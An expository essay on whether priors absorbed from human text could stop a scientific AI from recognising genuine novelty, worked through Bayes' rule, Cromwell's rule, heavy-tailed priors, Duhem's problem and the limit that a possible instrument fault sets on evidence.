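# Can priors learned from human text stop a scientific AI from recognising something new?

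## The worry, and what a prior is in a language model

A large language model is a computer program that learns to predict text from a very large body of human writing. Researchers now use such models to read papers, propose hypotheses, write analysis code and plan experiments. In this work, the models draw on what people have already written about the world, including what people believe is impossible. Eventually an experiment will produce a result that nothing in that writing predicts, and a person or a program will have to decide whether it is a mistake or a discovery. Such results are usually mistakes, so a system with very firm expectations will judge most of them correctly, but it may dismiss a rare and important discovery as another mistake.

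The best-known statement of this worry is in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) by David Silver and Richard Sutton, who work on reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error. They imagine an agent trained on the thoughts and expert answers of an earlier age. Five thousand years ago, it might have reasoned about a physical problem using animism, the idea that spirits inhabit things. A thousand years ago it would have reasoned in theistic terms, 300 years ago in terms of Newtonian mechanics, and 50 years ago in terms of quantum mechanics. People moved beyond each way of thinking by making hypotheses, running experiments and revising their principles. Silver and Sutton write that an agent that doesn't test its ideas against the world in this way becomes "an echo chamber of existing human knowledge".

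The argument makes two claims. The first is that a model can't find an undiscovered law by copying text, because the law isn't in the text. The second is that an agent that has absorbed its teachers' assumptions will interpret new evidence through them. Access to a laboratory solves the first problem but may not solve the second. This makes the worry serious, because a model with that access could still attribute the decisive result to a faulty sensor. *The Industrialization of Research* (2026) extends the concern to science as a whole. If people rely on AI to judge which anomalies deserve attention, science will probably produce many more incremental results and fewer changes of framework.

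Silver and Sutton's essay supports the resistance claim with history and analogy but no experiments. The history is also ambiguous, because the physicists who replaced Newtonian mechanics had all learned it first.

### The case for inherited knowledge

The opposing view is that human knowledge makes discovery possible. Silver and Sutton concede part of this. They credit human data with giving models their breadth and note that the strong priors it supplies reduce the need for blind exploration. Their leading example, the theorem-proving program AlphaProof, started from around a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians and then generated a hundred million more by interacting with a proof checker.

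*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) gives the view a mathematical form. Its key statistic is the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data, which indicates how much remains unseen, by the Good–Turing estimate. Similarly, a naturalist who keeps meeting species only once can expect to find many more. Both discoveries and false inventions have to come from the unseen part. The paper assumes a frontier of candidate statements, each with a probability of being true between α and β given the training data. The expected ratio of discoveries to falsehoods on that frontier then lies between α/(1 − α) and β/(1 − β). If every candidate has an even chance of being true, the model produces on average one falsehood for each discovery.

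They then trained models from two open-weight families on data with controlled rates of once-seen facts. The models had to generate chemical formulas with specified properties and propose changes to DNA sequences that would achieve a target regulatory activity. A discovery counted only if the model exactly recovered an answer that postdated its training. Models trained on more once-seen facts consistently made more discoveries. Uzunoglu and colleagues also mention in passing that, while they were working, frontier models contributed to a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a well-known problem in algebra. Both results are good evidence against a strict version of the supply claim, but they don't test the resistance claim. Neither of the two tasks gave a model a result that contradicted what it had learned, and in mathematics a proof or a calculation can settle a question, which one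 strange laboratory reading cannot do.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule makes it possible to say exactly how expectation and evidence combine. Take two rival hypotheses, H1 and H2, and some evidence E. A learner's prior is how probable it holds each hypothesis before it sees E, and its posterior is how probable it holds each one afterwards. The rule is:

P(H1 | E) / P(H2 | E) = [P(H1) / P(H2)] × [P(E | H1) / P(E | H2)]

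The posterior odds equal the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is under H1 than under H2.

Suppose a laboratory cools a new compound and its electrical resistance drops to zero at a temperature where accepted theory rules this out. The prior odds that the effect is real are 1 to 1,000, and the reading is 50 times more probable if the effect is real than if it is not. The posterior odds are then 1 to 20, a probability of just under 5%, so a learner that remains doubtful is reasoning correctly. A second, independent measurement with the same result multiplies the odds by 50 again, to 2.5 to 1, or about 71%. If the prior odds had been 1 to 1,000,000, the odds after two such measurements would be only 1 to 400, and it would take four to pass even odds.

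The second multiplication is valid only if the two measurements are independent under each hypothesis. If a loose wire caused the first reading, it will probably cause the second too, so the second adds almost no evidence. The rule also cannot raise a prior of exactly zero, called a dogmatic prior, however strong the evidence. And it only moves probability among the hypotheses the learner already has, so it cannot find the true hypothesis if that is not one of them. Statisticians call this misspecification.

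### Learned knowledge and context

A language model gets its initial expectations from pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. The model processes huge quantities of text and adjusts its weights, the internal numbers that determine its output, to give more probability to the word that actually comes next. Multiplying these next-word probabilities gives the probability of a whole passage. In *Express Your Doubts*, Wagner and Abend (2025) describe pretraining as estimating a distribution, so an ideal pretrained model would reproduce the frequencies of its training text.

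Later training has a different aim. Developers fine-tune the model on instructions paired with helpful responses, then use reinforcement learning to reward outputs that people prefer or that come from successful reasoning. Wagner and Abend point out that each reward attaches to a single output, so a model maximises its reward by putting all its probability on the highest-scoring answer. Developers usually add a penalty that keeps the model close to the pretrained distribution. If "instrument fault" is the right diagnosis for nineteen anomalies in twenty, a model that maximises the accuracy of single answers should give that diagnosis for all twenty, even if it has the odds exactly right.

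The model's learned knowledge is what its weights hold after all this. Its context is what it reads while it works, such as a question, a table of measurements or its own earlier reasoning. In ordinary use the weights stay fixed, so a surprising result can affect the model only through the context. Context can change the model's answers. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) had two models write five separate pieces of reasoning about the same case, then asked repeatedly for a probability after each one. Around half of the variation in the answers to a given case depended on which piece of reasoning came before.

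### In what sense a model has a prior

A pretrained model has a prior in at least one sense, since it assigns some probability to any string of text. But this is a distribution over what people write, and people don't write about things in proportion to how often they occur. Wagner and Abend cite a finding that language models tend to describe bananas as green, presumably because writers seldom mention that a banana is yellow. Similarly, if a tenth of the population thinks the Earth is flat, a faithful model of human statements will produce that claim one time in ten, even though the evidence doesn't support it. The same mismatch should occur with strange laboratory readings. The frequency of "instrument error" in text depends on what scientists publish and find worth mentioning, so it may be far from the rate at which strange readings are errors.

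One can instead ask the model to state a probability, though researchers disagree about whether to trust this over its word probabilities. Wagner and Abend favour asking, because even a model that aims only at accuracy can then report its uncertainty. They admit that the stated numbers are often poorly calibrated, meaning that claims given a 70% chance do not come true about 70% of the time. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) summarises a review by Steyvers and Peters, which reports that models' stated confidence is less reliable than the confidence recoverable from their word probabilities, and more prone to be too high.

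A model's actions can also differ from what it reports. *From Model Choice to Model Belief* (2025) describes a model whose stated choice probabilities differed from those implied by its choices. *Confident at the moment of action* (2026) found that a model's stated belief and its chosen move can disagree in a game with hidden information. Yamin and colleagues (2026) propose a test in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*. If a stated probability captures all the information the model has, the model's actions should carry no further information about the truth. If they do, the model has information that its stated probability leaves out.

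The gap seems to narrow as models improve. Smolin and Wilder asked a range of models 16 differently worded questions about each of 500 cases in three domains: screening for kidney disease, the party game Werewolf, and forecasting social science experiments. They then inferred a single degree of belief from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the others. For the highly capable models, the predictions ranked cases correctly about 80 to 95% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. In the best models, one directly stated probability supplied over 90% of that predictive power. Weaker models were much less coherent, and often needed more confidence to act when the same decision was framed as a bet. For a strong current model, a stated probability is therefore a fair guide to behaviour, at least in domains like these, where no case requires the model to give up established science.

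Researchers can also infer a prior from a model's behaviour. In logarithms, Bayes' rule is a sum, log posterior odds = log prior odds + log likelihood ratio, so if the evidence favours no answer, any remaining preference comes from the prior. Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026), in *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, applied this to shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places along the alphabet. They gave three small models random strings and asked for the shift. A random string hides no message, so all 26 shifts were equally plausible, yet each model clearly favoured some of them. Gemma 3 4B concentrated on a single shift, which might reflect the traditional Caesar cipher's shift of three. Cheng and colleagues note that the prior they recover summarises behaviour and need not exist as an object inside the model.

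### Anomalies, errors, flukes and novelty

An anomaly is an observation that the learner's accepted theory makes very improbable. It may be an error, a fluke or a sign of genuine novelty. A reading of zero resistance is an error if a loose wire produced it. It is a fluke if the equipment works, the theory is right and chance alone produced the reading. Flukes are common in large datasets. If each of 1,000 independent measurements has a one-in-a-thousand chance of some wild deviation, there is a 63% chance of seeing at least one. Genuine novelty is a true regularity or entity that the accepted theory excludes or has no concept for. In *AI for Science Needs Scientific Alignment*, Thais, Trotta and colleagues (2026) ask that scientific AI flag contradictions with established knowledge instead of ignoring them. That is a modest standard, since a system can flag an anomaly before anyone knows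 which kind it is.

In *Strong Novelty Regained*, the philosopher Heather Champion describes an anomaly from quantum optics that proved real. Krenn and colleagues had an algorithm search for arrangements of optical parts that would produce highly entangled states of light. The algorithm could use only two crystals, and the researchers believed that each generated photon pairs entangled in three dimensions, so they expected at most 3 × 3 = 9 dimensions. The algorithm returned a design with ten. When the researchers investigated, they found that their calculation had left out an event in which both crystals fire together. Both sides of the argument can cite this case. The algorithm tried the arrangement because it did not share the researchers' expectation, but that expectation is also why the researchers recognised the result as remarkable.

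Novelty also comes in degrees. The smallest change is a new value for a constant in a known law. A new form of law is a bigger change, as if gravity weakened with the cube of distance instead of the square. A new concept, such as curved spacetime, is bigger still, because the old vocabulary can't express it. Champion reports a related scale that the philosopher Ratti drew up for biology, which runs from adding a model to an existing family, through revising the family, to changing the concepts behind it. Ratti holds that machine learning in practice achieves only the first. He argues that much of the resistance to novelty comes from people, because the training examples are labelled with human concepts and biologists judge any unexpected output by existing theory.

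Champion disagrees, arguing that labelling a phenomenon is different from understanding it. For example, researchers trained a neural network on the locations of earthquakes and their aftershocks, both familiar categories. It predicted aftershock locations far better than existing theory did (0.849 against 0.583, on a scale where 0.5 is chance), and its predictions led them to three physical quantities that account for nearly all of the pattern. She also rejects strictly ranking changes to concepts above enlargements of theory, since enlarging a theory can matter just as much to science. She thinks that rigidly held theory about the phenomenon itself does severely constrain learning. The dispute then becomes about how firmly a learner holds its prior beliefs, rather than whether it has them.

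The grades of novelty matter for a Bayesian learner even if they don't reflect how important a discovery is. A new parameter value is usually already among the learner's hypotheses, so the learner will find it given enough data, but a new concept may not be among them.

For a model to learn something from the zero-resistance reading, four things have to go right. It has to notice the anomaly, perhaps among thousands of ordinary readings. It has to identify the right cause, distinguishing a property of the compound from a loose wire. It has to have an explanation, either from training or by constructing one itself. And the evidence has to outweigh the prior. A model with moderate priors can still fail at any of the first three, so a missed discovery is not by itself a sign that the prior was too strong.

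## How strong a prior must be to block learning

If the first three steps have gone well, the true explanation is among the learner's hypotheses and only the prior can still block learning. If the list of hypotheses is also finite and informative evidence keeps arriving, a prior blocks learning permanently only if it gives the true explanation a probability of zero. Any other prior only delays learning, though the delay may be longer than a laboratory can wait.

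### Why probability zero is permanent

A prior of zero stays at zero because Bayes' rule can only multiply it. The statistician Dennis Lindley (1980), in *The Bayesian Approach to Statistics*, pointed out that the usual Bayesian axioms don't forbid such a prior. He thought it unreasonable to hold out against all possible evidence, so he proposed also requiring that no possible value of an unknown quantity have probability zero. For a continuous quantity, the equivalent requirement is that the probability density not be zero anywhere. He called this Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell, who advised the Church of Scotland to remember that it might be wrong. Lindley exempted logic, so someone who has calculated the millionth digit of π can give the other nine digits probability zero.

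It is easy to give a hypothesis zero probability by accident. In Lindley's example, a scientist models a sequence of ones and zeros as tosses of a fair coin. The model gives every possible sequence some probability, but it gives every bias other than one half a probability of zero. After 100 zeros in a row, it therefore still gives a one-half chance that the next toss is a one. A second scientist, who treats the bias as unknown, learns quickly from the run of zeros. But if the ones and zeros strictly alternate, she also keeps predicting one half, because her model excludes any influence of one toss on the next. Lindley advises working with a simple model but giving it a probability slightly below one, and abandoning it when unexpected data lower that probability.

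A learner's confidence that it is well calibrated does not protect it from a prior that blocks learning. Lindley cites a theorem by Dawid that every Bayesian assigns probability 1 to being well calibrated. The believer in the fair coin gives 100 straight zeros a probability of about 10⁻³⁰, so that possibility hardly affects how well he expects to do. Testing by an outsider is a better check. Pomatto, Al-Najjar and Sandroni (2014), in *Merging and testing opinions*, note that anyone can test an honestly reported opinion by picking an event that it makes very improbable and rejecting the opinion if that event occurs.

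### How long a small prior delays learning

If independent observations are each 10 times more probable under the true hypothesis than under its rival, n of them multiply the prior odds of the true hypothesis by 10ⁿ. Prior odds of 10⁻⁶ become even after 6 observations, and prior odds of 10⁻²⁰ after 20, so prior odds a hundred trillion times smaller require only 14 more observations. A prior of zero stays at zero after any number of observations.

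The delay is short because the odds in favour of the true model grow exponentially with the number of observations. *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* (2025), which compares ways of learning in financial markets, restates the general result for a learner with a finite set of models. If the true model is one of them and has a positive prior, the logarithm of its odds grows in proportion to the number of observations.

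Weaker evidence takes longer. The table gives the number of independent observations needed to reach at least even odds.

| Prior odds | Likelihood ratio 10 | Likelihood ratio 2 | Likelihood ratio 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1,000 | 3 | 10 | 73 |
| 1 to 10⁶ | 6 | 20 | 145 |
| 1 to 10²⁰ | 20 | 67 | 484 |
| 0 | never | never | never |

Real observations don't all favour the same hypothesis. Suppose a coin lands heads 80% of the time, and a learner considers only two hypotheses, that the coin has this bias and that it is fair. Each head is 1.6 times as probable under the true hypothesis as under the fair one, and each tail is 0.4 times as probable. On average, a flip multiplies the odds in favour of the true hypothesis by about 1.21. Overcoming prior odds of 1 to a million takes about 72 flips, and overcoming odds of 1 to 10²⁰ takes about 239.

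The same evidence can therefore justify belief in one claim and continued doubt about another. John D. Cook's post *musicians drunks and oliver cromwell* (2008) compares a musician who says he can identify composers with a drunk who says he can predict coin tosses. Each is right ten times out of ten. If every question has two possible answers, this multiplies the odds of a real ability over guessing by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, in both cases. Someone who starts with even odds that the musician has the ability ends at about 1,000 to 1 in favour. If the same person starts at 1 to a million for the drunk, the odds end at about 1 to 1,000, and ten more correct predictions would make them slightly better than even.

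### When different priors lead to agreement

David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a much more general result in 1962. Suppose two learners start with different priors and watch the same endless stream of data. Suppose also that the first learner doesn't give probability zero to anything the second considers possible, a condition called absolute continuity. Then, with probability one as the second learner calculates it, their forecasts of the entire future become as close as one likes. Parmigiani (2012) summarised this in his talk *The Contributions of David Blackwell to Bayesian Decision Theory* as agreement among all "rational (and not too opinionated) agents" who share enough data.

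The theorem also applies to learning the truth when we replace the second learner with the real process that generates the data. A learner who has ruled out nothing that can happen will then eventually forecast almost as well as someone who knows the process. Pomatto and colleagues give both readings and show that this condition is essentially necessary as well as sufficient.

The theorem covers some universal laws. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) applies it to the hypothesis that all ravens are black. No finite number of black ravens proves this hypothesis. But if a learner's prior gives the true process positive weight, the learner's probability for the hypothesis approaches the probability that the true process gives it.

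The condition works in one direction only. In an example from QuantEcon's online lecture *Merging of Opinions*, one learner considers only coins that land heads less than half the time, while the other considers every bias. If the true chance of heads is 0.3, the broader learner gradually drops the higher values and the two agree. If it is 0.7, the narrower learner can never come to agree with the broader one, however many flips they both see.

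The theorem has two important limits. First, it doesn't guarantee how quickly opinions will converge. A QuantEcon lecture simulated a sceptic who initially expected heads 11% of the time and an optimist who expected them 89% of the time. Across 80 simulated coins, their disagreement about the whole sequence of future flips, measured on a scale from 0 to 1, still averaged 0.49 after 500 flips and 0.30 after 2,000. Agreement came slowest for coins that almost never landed heads, because the optimist's prior gave such coins hardly any probability.

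The second limit is that the theorem's condition is stricter than it looks. A smooth prior over a coin's chance of heads gives every exact value probability zero. If the true chance is exactly 0.65, the theorem doesn't apply, and the learner's forecasts of the infinite future never merge with the true probabilities. The forecast for the next flip still converges to 0.65, which is what matters in practice. But in models with infinitely many parameters, the posterior can fail to settle on the truth even though the prior does not exclude it, according to work by Diaconis and Freedman that QuantEcon cites.

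### A prior that moves too slowly

A coin also shows how a prior can satisfy Cromwell's rule and still be very rigid. Statisticians often describe beliefs about a coin's bias with a Beta distribution, written Beta(a, b). It acts as if the learner had already seen a heads and b tails. After k heads in n further flips, the estimated chance of heads is

(a + k) / (a + b + n)

A learner with a Beta(5000, 5000) prior is 95% sure that a coin's chance of heads lies between 0.49 and 0.51, but the coin actually lands heads 80% of the time. After 100 flips with 80 heads, the learner's estimate is 5,080/10,100, or about 0.503. After 10,000 flips it is 13,000/20,000, or 0.65, and after a million it is 0.797. A learner who started by treating every bias as equally likely would have reached 0.79 after the first 100 flips.

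The learner who gave the true hypothesis odds of 1 to a million needed only about 72 flips to reach even odds. A learner with the Beta prior is much slower because that prior puts far less than a millionth of its probability near 0.8. Its density at 0.8 is about 10⁹⁶⁹ times lower than at 0.5. Someone who chose this prior to express confidence in a fair coin probably didn't intend such an extreme ratio, which is a by-product of the formula.

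The learner also becomes more confident while it is still wrong. The standard deviation of its belief falls from 0.005 at the start, when its estimate is 0.5, to about 0.003 after 10,000 flips, when its estimate is 0.65. The true value is then more than 40 standard deviations away. In principle, more flips would correct the error. Jewson (2026) notes in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* that the influence of the prior declines as the sample grows, whereas more data generally can't repair a wrong model.

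Such a prior is reasonable if the learner has actually flipped this coin 10,000 times and seen 5,000 heads. If those flips came from other coins, the formula gives this coin's own record much too little weight. A learner that applies long experience of ordinary materials to a new compound may make the same mistake.

### Why the tails decide a conflict

Spreading one millionth of the Beta prior's probability evenly over every possible bias removes most of the delay. Before any flips, the learner is almost exactly as confident that the coin is fair as it was with the original prior. After 100 flips with 80 heads, however, its estimate is 0.78 instead of 0.503. The difference is in the tails of the prior, meaning the probability it gives to values far from its centre.

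The simplest case is a single measurement. Suppose a learner's prior for some quantity is a normal distribution centred at 0 with a standard deviation of 1. An instrument whose errors are also normal, with standard deviation 1, gives a reading of 10. The posterior is then a normal distribution centred at 5, a value that neither source supports, since it is five standard deviations from both the prior's centre and the reading. The posterior's standard deviation is 0.71 whether the reading is 10 or 0, so the learner is no more uncertain after a result it considered almost impossible than after one it expected.

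Each source in effect pulls the estimate towards its own centre. With normal distributions, the pull increases in proportion to the distance, so the estimate settles halfway between two equally precise sources. A Cauchy distribution looks similar near its centre but has much heavier tails. At a distance of 10, its density is about 0.003, while the normal density is about 10⁻²². The pull of a Cauchy distribution is strongest at a distance of 1 and then fades.

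If the prior is a Cauchy distribution and the errors are normal, the posterior peaks at about 9.8, so the learner largely accepts the reading. If the prior is normal and the errors follow a Cauchy distribution, the peak is at about 0.2, because the learner treats the reading as a wild error and keeps its old belief. If both are Cauchy distributions, the posterior has two equal peaks, close to 0 and 10, and is almost seven times lower at 5. This two-peaked posterior is arguably the best response to one strange reading, since either the theory or the reading is probably wrong and there is little reason to believe a value halfway between them.

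A learner that assumes heavy-tailed errors can still move away from its prior if enough independent readings agree. With the normal prior and Cauchy errors, eleven readings of exactly 10 leave most of the probability below 8. After a twelfth, about 85% of it is above 8. The learner's estimate can therefore seem stuck near the prior for many readings and then shift suddenly.

*Robustness against conflicting prior information in regression* (2021) traces the idea to Bruno de Finetti in 1961, with formal theory following from Dawid in 1973, Hill in 1974 and O'Hagan in 1979. Unlike a prior that is simply widened, a heavy-tailed prior can stay narrow in the middle, so the learner keeps most of the benefit of what it knew when the data agree with expectations. O'Hagan and Pericchi (2012) review fifty years of this work in *Bayesian heavy-tailed models and conflict resolution*. They argue that a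 compromise between two sources of information is unrealistic when it contradicts both. With heavy tails, the learner typically favours one source and partly or wholly rejects the other as the conflict grows.

However, people usually know very little about the tails. Fúquene, Cook and Pericchi point out that in clinical trials, earlier studies may provide a lot of information about the likely size of an effect and almost none about how probable an extreme one is. Statisticians often choose a conjugate prior, which keeps the same mathematical form after updating, because it makes the calculation easy. The normal and Beta priors above are both conjugate. According to *Applying Meta-Analytic-Predictive Priors with the R Bayesian evidence synthesis tools* (2019), such priors always produce a compromise between the prior and the data, while a heavy-tailed prior built from past trials has almost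 no influence when the new trial contradicts it. Fúquene and colleagues call light-tailed conjugate priors "dogmatic". In a stricter sense the word describes a prior of exactly zero, but the Beta example shows why they chose it.

In these results, a heavy-tailed prior lets conflicting data override the old theory, but a heavy-tailed error model protects the theory just as effectively, so someone has to judge which source is more likely to be badly wrong. The tails must also be heavy enough. Jewson reports that in some regression problems even the tails of Student's t, a standard heavy-tailed choice, weren't heavy enough for outliers to be ignored. O'Hagan and Pericchi note that the proofs cover only fairly simple models, not ones as complex as those in routine use. The proofs also don't show whether a language model would favour the old theory or the new data.

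### When a prior is near-dogmatic in practice

By convention, particle physicists announce a discovery at five sigma, when the signal is five standard deviations above what the background alone would produce. *Statistics for Searches at the LHC* (2013) gives the chance of a background fluctuation this large as 2.9 × 10⁻⁷. It also questions whether one threshold can suit every claim, since most particle physicists would have bet on the Higgs boson well before anyone detected it. *Discovering the Significance of 5 sigma* (2013) gives the opposite example, a claim that proton collisions do not conserve energy. Physicists would want extremely strong evidence for that because their prior for it is so low.

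With normal errors, a five-sigma result can favour a new effect over chance by at most e^(25/2), or about 270,000 to 1. Someone who began with even odds on the Higgs boson would have almost no doubt left after such a result. If the prior odds on a violation of energy conservation were 1 to 10¹², the same result would raise them to at most about 1 to 4 million. Reaching even odds would take at least 7.4 sigma. Significance grows with the square root of the amount of data, so this requires about 2.2 times as much data as five sigma, a fairly small increase for ruling out chance alone against such a small prior.

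Systematic errors are harder to remove than statistical fluctuations. *Reproducibility and Replication of Experimental Particle Physics Results* (2020) describes five sigma as effectively eliminating statistical fluctuations, which leaves systematic effects as the main alternative to a discovery. If a faulty instrument would produce the same signal every time, repeating the measurement on it adds little evidence for a discovery, and the total is limited however many times it is repeated.

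A prior is therefore near-dogmatic only in relation to the evidence that a learner can expect to get. For N independent observations, it is near-dogmatic roughly when

log(1 / prior odds) > N × average log likelihood ratio

For the zero-resistance compound, overcoming prior odds of 1 to a million took four independent measurements. Those odds are near-dogmatic for a laboratory that can make only three measurements, but not for one that can make a fourth. Similarly, the Beta(5000, 5000) prior is near-dogmatic for someone who can make 100 flips and almost harmless for someone who can make ten million. The prior may also affect how many measurements are made, because a learner that chooses its own experiments may see no reason to make a second measurement.

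## Blaming the instrument instead of the theory

A learner that reads zero resistance can keep its theory by deciding that the voltmeter is broken. It can dismiss any anomaly this way, including a real one, so it matters how much evidence the learner needs to rule out a faulty instrument.

The French physicist and philosopher Pierre Duhem observed that no experiment tests a theory on its own. To predict the compound's resistance, a physicist needs the accepted theory and some auxiliary assumptions: that the meter works, that its contacts touch the sample, that the thermometer is right, and that the sample really is the new compound. If the theory and these assumptions together imply a reading above zero, a reading of zero proves only that at least one of them is false. *How to never be wrong* (Gershman, 2018) quotes Duhem's conclusion that "the experiment does not designate which one should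 be changed".

### The moon's acceleration

When a prediction fails, probability can divide the blame between the theory and the auxiliary assumptions, which logic alone can't do. The philosopher Jon Dorling showed how in 1979, using an episode from nineteenth-century astronomy. The moon seemed to be speeding up very slightly. Laplace had calculated that Newtonian theory predicted this, and astronomers counted it as a triumph for the theory. Adams then found a mistake in Laplace's mathematics, and the corrected prediction no longer matched the observations. Astronomers treated this as a minor embarrassment. They kept Newton's theory and gave up the auxiliary assumption that nothing was slowing the earth's rotation enough to matter. If friction from the tides lengthens the day, the moon will appear to speed up when astronomers time it in days.

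Dorling asked whether this was dogmatism or good reasoning. He supposed that a typical astronomer independently gave the theory a probability of 0.9 and the auxiliary 0.6. If the auxiliary was false, some unknown influence was at work, and the observation was equally probable whether Newton was right or wrong. If the auxiliary was true and Newton was wrong, the observation was only a fiftieth as probable as when the auxiliary was false, because few rival theories would produce such an effect. The table multiplies each prior by the relative probability of the observation, then rescales the products so they add up to 1.

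| Theory | Auxiliary | Prior | Relative probability of observation | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | 0.54 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| True | False | 0.36 | 1 | 0.36 | 0.897 |
| False | True | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.0012 | 0.003 |
| False | False | 0.04 | 1 | 0.04 | 0.100 |

The theory's probability falls from 0.9 to 0.897, while the auxiliary's falls from 0.6 to 0.003. Dorling's figures are correct.

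It is tempting to conclude that the auxiliary took the blame because it was the less probable of the two. Dorling (1982), in *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem*, found that this matters much less than he had first thought. If the theory starts at 0.6 and the auxiliary at 0.9, they end at 0.56 and 0.067, so the auxiliary still collapses. The decisive number is the fiftieth. Calling it r, the odds on the theory change by a factor of

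1 / (1 + r × odds on the auxiliary)

With r = 0.02 and odds of 1.5 on the auxiliary, the factor is 1/1.03, so the theory's odds fall by 3%. If every rival theory had predicted the acceleration, r would be 1 and the theory's probability would have fallen to 0.78. If astronomers had also been 99% sure of the auxiliary, it would have fallen to 0.08. Dorling thought the social sciences were often in this position. Marx predicted that workers' living standards would decline, and nearly every rival theory predicted the rise that occurred.

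At the other extreme, a learner that knows of no rival theory able to explain the reading has r = 0. Its confidence in its theory then doesn't fall, even if it was 99.999% sure of the instrument beforehand. A language model that blames the voltmeter may therefore have only a moderate prior for the accepted theory but know of no other theory that predicts zero resistance.

The philosopher Deborah Mayo thinks that Dorling's calculation describes the astronomers' verdict without justifying it. She points out in *Duhem, Kuhn, and Bayes* (1996) that swapping the numbers for theory and auxiliary makes the same arithmetic count against the theory instead. She also objects to the final 0.003. The astronomers had only weak evidence for the auxiliary, so in her view the anomaly showed that they could not yet blame Newton. It gave them no positive reason to blame the tides, which would take a separate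 and demanding test. This criticism is fair, since Dorling's inputs are guesses about what astronomers would have bet. It applies at least as strongly to what a language model has learned about faulty instruments from text. But a Bayesian can agree with Mayo that the next step is to test the auxiliary.

### Rational stubbornness

Gershman uses this kind of calculation to argue that people can hold on to beliefs after apparent refutation through sound inference, and not only through the wishful thinking that psychologists often blame. This can happen if a person has a strong prior for the central belief and can readily think of auxiliary explanations that would make the awkward observation probable. He considers an explanation ad hoc if it had a low prior and fits the data very well, and the mathematics allows such explanations.

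The astronomer Le Verrier twice kept Newton's theory and proposed an unseen planet to explain why a known one had strayed from its predicted orbit. He and Adams did this independently for Uranus, and astronomers found Neptune a year later. For Mercury, Le Verrier proposed a planet called Vulcan. Several astronomers reported seeing it, and he died believing in it, but the real explanation was general relativity. His reasoning was much the same in both cases, and at the time his success with Neptune would have been a good argument for Vulcan.

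The physicist E. T. Jaynes analysed a more extreme case in *Mrs Stewart's telepathic powers*, a section of his textbook *Probability Theory*. In a published experiment, Gloria Stewart guessed cards with a one-in-five chance of being right each time. She made 9,410 correct guesses in 37,100 trials, where chance predicts about 7,420, give or take 77. If the only possibilities are chance and an ability to guess correctly 25.36% of the time, the data favour the ability by about 10¹³⁶ to 1. Jaynes put his prior for telepathy at 10⁻¹⁰, so on this calculation he should have been certain of it.

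Jaynes remained unconvinced because the experimenters might have made recording errors or left out bad days, or Mrs Stewart might have used a small mirror. He called all of these "deception", whether or not anyone intended it. They make the high score about as likely as telepathy does, so the score can't change the odds between them. If deception had a prior of one in a thousand, the odds on telepathy would end up at about 1 to 10 million. A higher score would only have made him more confident of deception. He adds that later investigation of these experiments supported that explanation.

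Jaynes knew that such reasoning can also lead people to reject the truth. In Laplace's youth, educated people dismissed reports of stones falling from the sky, and they changed their minds only after a fall at Laigle in 1803 left fragments for scientists to study. Jaynes met similar disbelief when he and a student developed a method that improved the resolution of certain signals by orders of magnitude. Colleagues found it easier to believe that the two were charlatans than that the method worked. More impressive results would not have persuaded them, but giving away the software did, because they could then run it on their own data.

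### The limit that a possible fault sets

The telepathy example is one case of a general limit. Suppose that, if the accepted theory is true, there is a probability f that the instrument has a persistent fault which would produce exactly the readings observed. Then, however many readings the laboratory takes,

P(readings | accepted theory) ≥ f

P(readings | real effect) ≤ 1

so the likelihood ratio in favour of the effect can never exceed 1/f.

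For the zero-resistance compound, suppose that a real effect always gives a reading of zero, and that a working instrument gives a false zero one time in 50, independently each time. After n readings the likelihood ratio is

1 / (f + (1 − f) / 50ⁿ)

| Readings | Likelihood ratio if f = 0 | Likelihood ratio if f = 1/1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 48 |
| 2 | 2,500 | 714 |
| 3 | 125,000 | 992 |
| 4 | 6,250,000 | just under 1,000 |
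| Any number | no limit | 1,000 |

If a learner gives a new theory prior odds of 1 to a million, and gives a 1 in 1,000 chance to an instrument fault that would produce the same readings, the theory's odds can never rise above 1 to 1,000, however many readings follow. Consistent readings instead raise the probability of a fault from 0.1% to about 99.9%, so the learner becomes surer that the instrument is broken. This happens even though the learner satisfies Cromwell's rule by giving the theory a prior probability above zero.

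If a second instrument's faults are independent of the first one's, both must fail together to mimic the effect, which has a probability of f², or one in a million. The limit on the likelihood ratio then rises to a million, so the odds can at best become even. With three such instruments the limit is a billion, and the odds can reach 1,000 to 1. But a fault common to all the instruments also limits the odds. If there is one chance in 10,000 that the sample is contaminated in a way that would mimic the effect in every instrument, the odds can't go above 1 to 100, no matter how many laboratories measure that sample.

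Checking the instrument also raises the limit. Suppose a calibration test would expose the fault 99 times in 100. If the instrument passes, f falls to about one in 100,000, and the limit rises from 1,000 to 100,000. One such test is more useful than a million further readings. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) notes that the most informative next step may be a quality-control experiment, and recommends reference materials and repetition on different equipment.

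The limit also depends on how likely the fault is to produce the observed pattern. "Something is wrong with the meter" is compatible with almost any reading, so it doesn't make any particular one very probable. A loose wire could easily give a reading of zero, but it would be unlikely to do so at the same temperature on every run. If it would produce that pattern only one time in 100, the limit becomes 1/(f × 0.01), or 100,000. A system that blames an instrument should therefore have to name the fault and say what else that fault would cause.

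### The ozone hole

According to a popular story, NASA would have discovered the Antarctic ozone hole first if its software had not thrown away the low readings as errors. Pukelsheim (1990) tried to trace the story in *Robustness of Statistical Gossip and the Antarctic Ozone Hole* and received a letter from Richard McPeters, who headed NASA's ozone processing team. McPeters attributed the story to an incorrect answer given in a television interview by a colleague who was not working on the ozone data at the time.

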